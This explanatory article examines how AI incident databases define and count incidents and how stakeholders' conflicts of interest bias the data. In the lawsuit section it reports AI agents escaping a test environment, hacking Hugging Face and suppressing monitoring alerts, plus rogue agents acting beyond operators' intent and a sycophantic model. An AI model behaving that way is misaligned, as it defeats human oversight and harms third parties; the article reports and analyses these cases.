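# Conflicts of interest in AI incident data, and how to check whether the data is reliable

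## What counts as an AI incident, and who keeps the records?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in actual harm. For example, a driverless car injures a cyclist, or police arrest the wrong man because facial-recognition software matched his face to a suspect's. Since the late 2010s, researchers, nonprofits, companies and governments have collected records of such events, partly on the model of aviation, where accident reports help engineers prevent repeat failures. People now use these records as evidence in arguments about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. But many of the people who compile the records stand to gain or lose from what is in them. A record's reliability depends first on what the writer counted as an incident, and then on who the writer was and what sources they used.

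### Two definitions and a red light

Two definitions carry most of the weight in this field, and they part ways over events that end without harm.

The first belongs to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public database run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The second comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event is an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

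- injury or harm to health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard.

In December 2016, one of Uber's self-driving test cars ran a red light in San Francisco, in front of a taxi with a dashboard camera, but hit nobody. The AIID lists the event as Incident 8, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of near harm. The AIID counts an event as near harm if the system helped create a chain of events that could easily have caused harm and something outside the system prevented that harm. Here, the outside factor was that nobody was in the car's way. Under the OECD's definition, the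 same event is a hazard because it injured no one and damaged nothing. Running a red light is illegal, but the OECD's list of rights-protecting laws does not include traffic rules.

Small changes to the story move it across the lines:

| Event | Under the AIID's rules | Under the OECD's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs the light and hits a pedestrian | Incident | Incident |
| The car runs the light and the crossing is empty | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
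| The car starts to run the light, detects its own error and brakes | Usually not an incident, because a built-in safeguard worked | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| An executive warns that driverless cars will cause a pile-up one day | Not an incident | Probably a hazard, to judge by how the OECD's monitor treats similar warnings |

Cases like the one in the last row do occur. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* recorded a television interview as a hazard. In the interview, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could take over the internet. The AIID's guide excludes forecasts by default if they come without an event.

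The AIID has a category for harm that has yet to occur or be detected, which it calls an "issue". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) say the category was needed because of a backlog of submissions that did not meet the incident definition. Paeth and colleagues said in 2024 that they would harmonise their issues with the OECD's hazards, though the October 2026 guide still uses the term "issue". Even if the two categories were merged, the AIID and the OECD would classify the red-light case differently, because the AIID counts near harm as an incident and the OECD does not.

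A third term, near miss, comes from safety engineering and means an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. Their category is broader than the AIID's near harm because it includes these events regardless of what prevented the harm. They note that as of July 2025 the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident.

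Under these definitions, the same case can be a hazard in one database and an incident in another. In September 2026, after an alert from the FBI, police in Argentina raided the home of a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack. The OECD monitor labelled the case a hazard because the attack never took place. An AIID editor would have to ask what stopped it. A police raid is an outside factor, which suggests near harm and therefore an incident. If the chatbot's own safeguards had stopped the plan, the case would probably not count as an incident.

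The AIID's editors apply a but-for test, counting an AI system as "implicated" if the particular harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. It need not be the only or main cause, and a listing does not mean that the system's developer did anything unlawful. The editors record what public sources allege or establish, marking the difference with words such as "reportedly", and do not rule on every factual claim.

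### Reports, incidents and datasets

A report is one document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the event itself, which may have many reports. A dataset is any structured collection of incidents, whether a public website, a regulator's file or a spreadsheet inside a company.

Counting reports as incidents inflates the total. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 8*, which concerns cars running red lights, has nine reports attached but counts as one incident. Counting incidents can also understate the number of failures. Fortune (2017), one of the nine reports, relayed a New York Times finding that the cars' mapping software had missed at least six red lights. Under the database's rule, a later lawsuit or investigation over the same event adds a report but not a new incident.

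The nine reports also contradict one another. Early coverage repeated Uber's explanation that human error was to blame. The company suspended the person monitoring the car and argued that such mistakes were the reason to build self-driving cars. Two months later the Times, drawing on two anonymous employees and internal documents, traced the violations to the software.

Uber had a conflict of interest because it was telling the public why its car had run a light while trying to win public acceptance for that same car. A conflict of interest is a circumstance that risks letting another interest sway someone's judgment about a duty, here the duty to give an accurate account. It does not by itself prove bias, and plenty of people with a stake report honestly, but it is a reason to look for a second source. The second source attributed the event to a program, not to a person as Uber had.

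Three further terms describe how good a dataset is.

**Accuracy** is how closely the entries match the best evidence about the events. For example, the AIID wrongly dates Incident 8 to 15 August 2014, more than two years before the event described in the reports attached to the entry.

**Completeness** is how much of what belongs in a dataset is actually there, and what belongs depends on the dataset's purpose. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* states that the database aims to represent "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. A database could fully meet that aim and still miss most of the harm that AI does.

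The **reporting rate** is the share of all real incidents that end up in the dataset. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Calculating such a rate requires an independent estimate of the true total. Bird strikes leave marks on aircraft, but a rejected job applicant may see no sign that a hiring algorithm was biased, so the true total for AI as a whole is unknown.

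### Who compiles what

#### Public databases

People write the AIID's entries. Anyone may submit a report, and two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, decide what happens to it. The work depends heavily on Atherton, whom the AI Incident Database's *About* page credits with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors together. Money and labour come from donations, sponsors and the Digital Safety Research Institute, whose engineers work on the site. In January 2026, McGregor sought more sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, and offered them "direct input into the development of the database" in return (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*). The database is free to read, and anyone can download all of it. By early November 2026, the incident numbers on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1814, though the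 number of incidents may be lower because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The collection had passed 5,000 reports by January 2026.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. Event Registry, a news-tracking company, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of stories that mention AI. Two language models then classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then article by article. The cluster gets the label that most of its articles receive. A third model writes the title, summary and details. All three models come from OpenAI, whose own products appear in the entries. AIM is public, and the OECD develops it with support from the philanthropic Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD does not independently verify the information.

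AIM is about ten times the size of the AIID. It listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards when its entries ran as late as 12 November 2026. Its total has not grown steadily. Two views of the site from mid-September gave about 17,629 and about 17,048, and the view with the more recent entries had the lower figure. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily intake as about 10 in one place and 30 in another; growth between September and November was closer to the higher number. AIM's total includes hazards, among them speeches and warnings, so the difference in size is a poor measure of how much harm each collection has found. How well either one captures what happened depends largely on what becomes public.

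Two other public collections are often mentioned. Like the AIID, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) takes submissions from the public, which its staff filter and publish. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all of its 1,600 incidents from the AIID, and a language-model pipeline owned by the company Arcola AI sorts them by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. Because the tracker uses only incidents selected by the AIID, agreement between the two about which harms are common is not independent confirmation.

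#### Companies' own disclosures

Developers can see things that journalists can't, such as what users typed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked attempts to use its Claude models for biological weapons research, missile guidance and cyberattacks. The company's own staff write this kind of disclosure, and the company pays for the work behind it. Outsiders can read what the company publishes, but not the underlying conversations.

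The public databases also draw on company disclosures. Two OECD entries, dated 10 and 11 September, are based on what Anthropic reported about misuse of its models. A reader who finds the same event in a company's report and in AIM may believe that two sources agree, when there is only one. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that a primary document can be authoritative about what an institution did and still be "self-protective about responsibility".

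#### Outside investigators' reports

Sometimes an organisation other than the developer examines an event and writes it up. In one small case, described in an OECD entry from September 2026, the consumer group Facua reported a Spanish online shop for using AI-generated images and videos of a fictitious young man with Down syndrome to sell handbags. The shop had promoted him publicly on TikTok.

An investigator who writes a report on an AI incident may be paid by donors, a government or the company under examination. The public can usually read the finished report. An investigation that needs a company's internal logs is harder, because the company can decide how much of them the investigator sees.

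#### Regulators' files

Government agencies hold the fourth kind of record. A company, a worker or a member of the public sends in a report, officials add their own findings, and taxpayers fund the system. Officials can read the whole file, but everyone else sees only what the agency releases. Wei and Heim distinguish systems that identify the person who reported from those that keep the name confidential or never collect it.

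Of the nine dangerous industries that Wei and Heim examined in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases. For general-purpose AI, they found legal duties to report incidents only in China and the European Union as of July 2025. Reporting is further along for cars, but official records can still be incomplete. According to the OECD monitor's machine-written summary from September 2026, federal investigations revealed that Tesla had withheld key data about two fatal crashes in which its driver-assistance software was active.

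### What rests on the data

McGregor lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations, corporations, consultants and researchers among those who rely on the AIID, and says that its research has informed national and international standards. The site had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. The OECD built AIM to give policymakers evidence. Lawmakers who write a duty to report "serious incidents" must first decide which events are worth reporting. Wei and Heim include estimating risks for insurance policies among the purposes of incident reporting, along with preventing repeats and testing whether safety measures work.

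Research and press claims often rely on the same few collections. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's material into 14 themes and tracks which of them are gaining or losing coverage. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts AIID figures for 2012 to 2024, taken from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. The chart is two steps removed from the editors who compiled the figures, and those editors keep adding incidents to past years.

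An editor's choice of what to look into can also affect incident counts. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, including a conspicuous cluster from Kosovo. He had noticed faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press to see what else it had reported. The cluster preserves cases that foreign media had mostly ignored, but on a chart of incidents by country it would look like a surge of AI harm in Kosovo.

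## Who has a stake in incident data, and how can that stake change it?

Nothing suggests that Atherton had anything to gain from finding incidents in Kosovo, but many of the people who supply, select or publicise incident data do have something to gain or lose, and their interests differ. For example, a company that sells a chatbot would usually prefer a short list of its failures, while a law firm looking for clients who say the chatbot hurt them would prefer a long one.

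A conflict of interest can distort incident data without anyone being dishonest, because reporting involves judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a strange output deserves a second look, whether to call it a fault or a harm, and whom to tell. When the facts support two defensible answers, a person with a stake will tend to pick the one that suits them, often without noticing. Even a modest stake can therefore do a lot of damage if nearly every entry is a judgement call, while a large one may do little if the facts leave no room for interpretation, as with a fatal crash that police attended.

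Most parties have reasons to lean in both directions:

| Party | Reasons to want fewer or milder incidents on record | Reasons to want more or worse ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Lawsuits, reputation, share price, new regulation | Advertising how powerful a model is or how well the company catches misuse |
| Safety groups and their funders | Keeping access to AI companies or money from them | Donations and attention go to problems that look large |
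| Claimants' lawyers | Leaving out cases that weaken a claim | More clients, and a pattern to show a court |
| Sellers of AI governance and security tools | Failures of their own products or their customers' | Worried customers buy more |
| Insurers | Avoiding payment for AI losses that a policy covers | Selling AI cover, or blaming AI for a loss that a policy excludes |
| News outlets | Slow or technical stories cost a lot and attract few readers | Dramatic stories attract many |
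| Governments | Secrecy, their own use of AI, a favoured national industry | Winning a case, or justifying a new law or agency |

A company can have mixed motives for publishing incident data. Anthropic's September report of blocked weapons research, for example, described both a danger and the company's vigilance. An insurer setting a price comes closest to benefiting from accuracy alone, because it loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses customers if it overestimates it.

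### The liability argument

The AIID's founder, McGregor, gives the best-developed account of why developers would understate incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) asks why companies have not joined him in sharing incident records, eight years after he began. His answer starts from the fact that an incident record describes harm. A claimant must establish harm to win damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and product liability is an extension of tort law. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's documents through discovery. A candid internal account of what went wrong and why is useful to engineers, but it is also what a claimant's lawyer would most like to find. McGregor calls the result a "perverse incentive structure", in which those best able to understand AI failures are the most reluctant to write them down.

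McGregor thinks the pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while plaintiffs in roughly two thousand similar suits waited for the outcome. Governments could collect the data themselves, but McGregor expects them to hold back too, because a public record of harms increases the liabilities of powerful companies. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing data is already normal. A government that collected only those incidents would have good data on hacked systems but little on other problems, such as unfair hiring software.

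Companies still keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes of flaws in a model. A company that is asked for its list of AI incidents may therefore truthfully say that it has none.

The argument describes a mechanism without measuring it, but one figure is consistent with it. The AIID began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. Companies might not respond because they fear lawsuits, or because they don't care about a small nonprofit's website.

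The lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are a better test. On 21 July 2026, the company announced that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two weeks later, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken the law, based on "facts already in the public record", and asked it to preserve all relevant documents. California sued in November. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Florida's complaint, filed in June, also quotes OpenAI's own words, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam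 Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. It cites the company's admission in April 2025 that one of its models had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

So McGregor is right that a company's candour can be used against it in court. The case fits his argument less well on two other points. First, OpenAI had kept count of its incidents but had not published the full number. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI had made public and more than outside researchers had found. Second, silence also carried a legal risk, because California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and stonewalling investigators as well as of running unsafe tests. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singles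 it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A company lawyer who read the complaint could conclude either that the company should publish less or that it should publish sooner.

McGregor also has a stake, since he runs a database that would matter more if companies contributed to it, and the post closes with an appeal for donations. But he spends much of the post admitting that the shared system he hoped for has not appeared, which does little to promote his database. His advice to companies deserves more scrutiny than his motives. He recommends that in-house lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liabilities. That could well make products safer, but outsiders would see at most the new requirement, not the harm that prompted it.

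### Six stages between a harm and a database

Fear of lawsuits acts mostly on what a company writes down and what it passes on. Other stakes act elsewhere. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a paper that McGregor co-wrote, describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone can detect it.
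2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

An incident has to pass all six, and a stake can widen or narrow any of them while everyone involved tells the truth.

Companies that do not look for incidents find few of them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The company has admitted that it was not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Monitoring costs money, and a firm that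 spends less on it also gets a cleaner record. A campaign group that spends a month trying to make one company's chatbot misbehave, and never tests the rival product, makes that company's record look worse.

At the attribution stage, someone has to decide whether AI was the cause. Uber, which had a self-driving car to defend, pointed to the human behind the wheel. Sellers of security products have the opposite incentive. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) studied ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, and the other two for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that used AI, and its subtitle called the attacks themselves "AI-Driven". The 2,272 included every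 attack listed for eight groups that the paper classed as using AI, whether or not AI played any part in the attack. MIT Sloan later withdrew the paper.

Whether an incident is recorded as a harm depends on the words people use. A support worker can truthfully close a complaint as "unexpected output", but a later search for "harm" will miss it. A campaign whose form is headed "Report an AI harm" will collect reports of harm, including some that a support worker would have filed as bugs.

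At the disclosure stage, OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face attack and some other incidents, but the higher total of more than 80 came out through the state's lawsuit. Governments also withhold incidents at this stage. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons. Law firms, by contrast, prompt more reports when they advertise for people who believe a product hurt them, some of whom would never otherwise have reported anything.

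Whether an incident gets recorded depends heavily on journalists, because the big public databases draw mainly on news. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of an incident that is likely to be included, in which an American chatbot produces something shocking, the output goes viral and the company issues a statement. Their example of an unlikely one is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes and is replaced by its owner before anyone identifies the pattern. An editor may prefer the first story simply because it will interest readers more. The company also has some influence over coverage, because reporters can write a second story about a public statement but not about a refund made quietly.

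People with a stake in incident data can argue for the definition of an incident that helps them. OpenAI reportedly admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Bonta's office, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The two descriptions need not mean the same thing, because an agent could escape its test environment without touching anyone else's computer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the 80 are the company's own reports and not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so it has a reason to prefer the phrase "cyber incidents".

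Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at each stage of reporting multiply. In an invented example, two firms each have 100 real incidents. The first firm's incidents have an 80% chance of passing each stage. The second firm is identical except that its lawyers discourage disclosure, so only 20% of the incidents that reach the fourth stage get through it. The data would then show about a quarter as many incidents at the second firm as at the first.

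| Incidents left after | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80 | 80 |
| Attribution | 64 | 64 |
| Recording | 51 | 51 |
| Disclosure | 41 | 10 |
| Capture | 33 | 8 |
| Scope | 26 | 7 |

The first firm's total is 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26, and the second's is 100 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 7. Anyone comparing the two in a database would conclude that the second firm is four times safer. The ratio would be the same if the leak were at any other stage, so the final counts can't be used to locate it.

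Small differences at every stage can distort the data more than one large difference. If the second firm's rate were 60% at every stage, which might look like ordinary sloppiness, about 5 of its incidents would appear and it would look more than five times safer than the first. This arithmetic covers only missing incidents. Overstatement adds entries that do not belong, as the ransomware paper did, and a database can have both problems at once. Mengesha and colleagues do not give a pass rate for any of the six stages, so these percentages are illustrative.

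### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured for decades how financial stakes affect published results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by the makers of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

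The reviewers did not find more of the usual methodological faults in the sponsored studies, which did better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checklists cannot explain. Part of the gap could have an innocent cause, since companies have good reason to fund trials of products they already expect to work. Newer figures are consistent with the review. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%).

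In AI, as in medicine, a stake can bias a body of evidence without leaving a visible fault in any one piece of it, but the size of the bias measured in medicine does not carry over to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship because most trial reports declare who paid and because trials within a field are often similar enough to pool. AI incidents differ too much from one another to pool, and a news story rarely states who stood to gain from it. Incident data is also about harm, where the Cochrane review's evidence is weakest. Only four papers compared how favourable the harm results were, and the ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large effect in the sponsors' favour, no effect, or an effect against them.

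A closer comparison for an AI incident database is FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse-event reports. Doctors, patients and lawyers send in reports, and FAERS records which of these groups each report came from. The best measurements from this data are of overstatement.

*Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined reports about isotretinoin, an acne drug that many patients had blamed for inflammatory bowel disease. The odds that a report on isotretinoin mentioned the disease were 579 times the odds for other drugs. But legal professionals had filed 85% of the isotretinoin reports that mentioned the disease (4,483 of 5,278), compared with only 11.5% of isotretinoin reports overall. The reports of the disease also clustered between 2009 and 2014, around the time of lawsuits over the drug. Large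 population studies have since found no meaningful link between the drug and the disease, according to the research summary in *Acne therapy with isotretinoin is well tolerated*. Even if all the lawyers' clients had taken the drug and had the disease, the reports would still have been badly misleading about whether one caused the other.

Reports filed by lawyers can still be useful. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked at bone death among people taking tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral drug that was also the subject of mass litigation. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the reports. When the researchers counted only reports from health professionals, the odds ratio fell from 157.9 to 6.33, still well above 1, which would mean no association. Canadian and Japanese files, where the researchers expected less solicited reporting, gave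 6.24 and 10.5. Litigation had apparently inflated the signal about 25-fold, but an association remained without the lawyers' reports. Reports of this kind cannot prove that a drug causes anything, but discarding the whole file would have meant losing a warning worth following up.

### Is pointing to a stake just an attack on the person?

One objection to considering stakes is that whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who makes it. An incident count may be correct whether it comes from an AI company or a campaigner. On this view, talk of stakes is a way to dismiss evidence without reading it, and people tend to raise only the stakes of those they already distrust. Almost everyone who collects incident data has some stake, so people can use this charge against any count they dislike.

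Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* describes Safe Security as the funder of the collaboration behind the ransomware paper and says two MIT professors sit on the company's board. Those ties don't show that the paper's claim that AI powers 80% of ransomware is wrong. Critics undermined the claim by checking the paper's sources. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of them mentions AI. Gooding was writing on the blog of another security company, which also has a stake, but anyone can check the advisories. Michael Siegel, a co-author, defended a more modest claim. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), he told critics that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware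 is rising and that "we should find a way to measure it".

The objection is therefore sound where the evidence is open, and a stake is at most a reason to check. But much incident data is not open. Outsiders cannot read a company's logs, so they have to decide how far to trust its account, and its interests matter to that decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an independent auditor would call a safe product safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. Hearing "safe" from the auditor multiplies the odds that the product is safe by 90/20, or 4.5. If the manufacturer would call a safe product safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 76% of the time, hearing "safe" from the manufacturer multiplies the odds by only 1.25. The manufacturer's statement may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the product is safe.

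By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents "more than 80" times. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the figure is a believable minimum. The state calls these cases "cyber incidents", which suits its own argument, so that label needs a separate check that outsiders can't make for now. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about what happened in those cases.

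## What happens when companies report their own incidents?

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about events that matter to the business. Their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, are therefore one place to look for a company's own account of harm caused by its AI systems. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched these filings for 307 incidents from the AIID and found a specific description of only four.

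That result could arise without a cover-up. During the years studied, US law imposed no general duty to report AI incidents, and a company may leave out of its filings anything too small to matter to investors. Companies that make or run driverless cars face a stricter rule. They must report certain crashes to a safety regulator within days, regardless of who was at fault, and at least one also publishes how far its cars have driven. Their record gives a better idea of what self-reporting can achieve and where it still fails.

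### Searching the securities filings

Chincholikar and Chawla, two independent researchers in New York, began with a copy of the AIID from 27 July 2026. It held 1,597 incidents, 1,389 of them from 2019 or later. For each incident, they took the organisations that the AIID lists as having developed or deployed the system and checked whether each was a US-listed company or belonged to one. An incident involving Waymo, for example, counts towards its parent company, Alphabet.

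This step excluded most incidents. In 398 cases the AIID named only individuals or generic actors, and in another 400 the researchers could not identify the organisation with enough confidence. A further 243 involved private companies such as OpenAI, which do not file these reports, 26 involved companies listed abroad, and 15 involved delisted companies. The remaining 307 incidents involved 21 companies, and four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 238 of these incidents.

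The researchers matched each incident to only one company, so they had to use judgement when an incident involved several listed companies. A second coder repeated the matching for 80 cases chosen for their difficulty, without seeing the original answers, and agreed on 66. All 14 disagreements were about incidents with more than one listed company to choose from, and none affected an incident that a company had disclosed.

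The researchers then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events for the 12 months after the incident, a window long enough to include an annual report. Extending it to 24 months turned up nothing more. Cutting it to six would have lost four of the seven disclosures they eventually found. They sorted the incidents by the most informative passage in the filings:

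| Class | What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | An identifiable description of the event | 4 (1.3%) |
| Legal consequence | A lawsuit, investigation or settlement arising from the event, without a proper description of it | 3 (1.0%) |
| Generic | A passage about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| None | Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

Suppose a company's driverless car hits a cyclist. A filing that describes the crash counts as specific, and one that mentions only the resulting investigation counts as a legal consequence. A filing that warns only that automated vehicles may be involved in accidents counts as generic. Chincholikar and Chawla call the generic and empty classes together the "disclosure shadow", which covers 300 of the 307 incidents, or 97.7%.

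To count as generic, a passage only has to name the kind of technology or the kind of harm, and just 84 of the 278 passages matched both. The researchers also did not check whether the passage predated the incident, so a standard warning that a company copies from one annual report to the next would count, even if nobody at the company had the incident in mind.

The exact figures are uncertain because there are so few disclosures. When a second coder classified a sample, they put the three cases in the legal-consequence class into the three other classes. The number of disclosures is between five and seven, depending on how those cases are resolved. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents, in case their search terms had missed something. They found no disclosures, but with a sample of 40, the search could still have missed disclosures for up to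 about 7% of incidents, or about 20 out of 300. Even then, more than 90% of the incidents would be absent from the filings.

### What an absence from the filings means

Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, such as a lawsuit the company may still win, materiality depends on both the likelihood and the size of the loss. A wrong answer from a chatbot is therefore unlikely to be material to shareholders of a company as large as Alphabet, even if it seriously harmed the person who relied on it.

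The seven disclosed incidents fit this explanation. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. Most of the others appeared in the filings through lawsuits or government investigations. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content led to a disclosure, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

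Severity of harm may also affect whether companies disclose an incident, but seven disclosures are too few to tell. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 with limited harm. The researchers calculate that even if companies were three times as likely to disclose severe incidents as those with limited harm, a study of this size would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time.

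The AIID draws on published sources, so all 307 incidents were already public. The study therefore measures how often companies repeated to investors what outsiders had reported. This is another reason not to read the 97.7% as a rate of concealment. Chincholikar and Chawla also say that the figure does not show any company broke the law. Measuring candour would require a list of incidents that only the company knew about.

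The study shows that securities filings are close to useless as a check on the AIID. An analyst who used them to reconstruct the public record of AI incidents would find about one in fifty. The study also undermines the common practice of measuring companies' openness by counting how often they mention AI risks. Most of these companies wrote about AI risks in the relevant year but didn't mention the incidents.

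A narrower reporting duty can reveal incidents that ordinary financial reporting would leave out. Since 2023, SEC rules have required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four days of deciding that it is material. In May 2026, CB Financial Services reported under these rules that somebody at its subsidiary, Community Bank, had exposed customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers through an unauthorised AI tool. The bank judged the incident material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows* notes that it did not expect a material effect on its finances. The rules would not have covered an equally harmful AI failure that exposed no data.

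Companies' voluntary disclosures tend to be late and incomplete. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold benefits if customers worry about rogue agents, and it counts the delay from the agent's first action, which may be well before the company noticed. But the data leaves out incidents that nobody made public, so companies' overall record is probably worse than these figures suggest. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of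 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found insufficient reporting by the developers and users of AI.

### The duty to report driverless-car crashes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance controls both steering and speed, but a human must supervise it constantly. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025:

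| Deadline | Systems covered | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Both kinds | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Automated driving only | A vehicle has to be towed away |
| The 15th of the following month | Automated driving only | Lesser crashes with expected damage above $1,000, or below it if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |

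The order closes several common loopholes in incident reporting. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

The company also doesn't get to decide whether its software was to blame. Its duty to report begins when it receives "notice" of a crash, which can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, and it must report even if it disputes what it has heard. A company that lies, leaves things out or reports late risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

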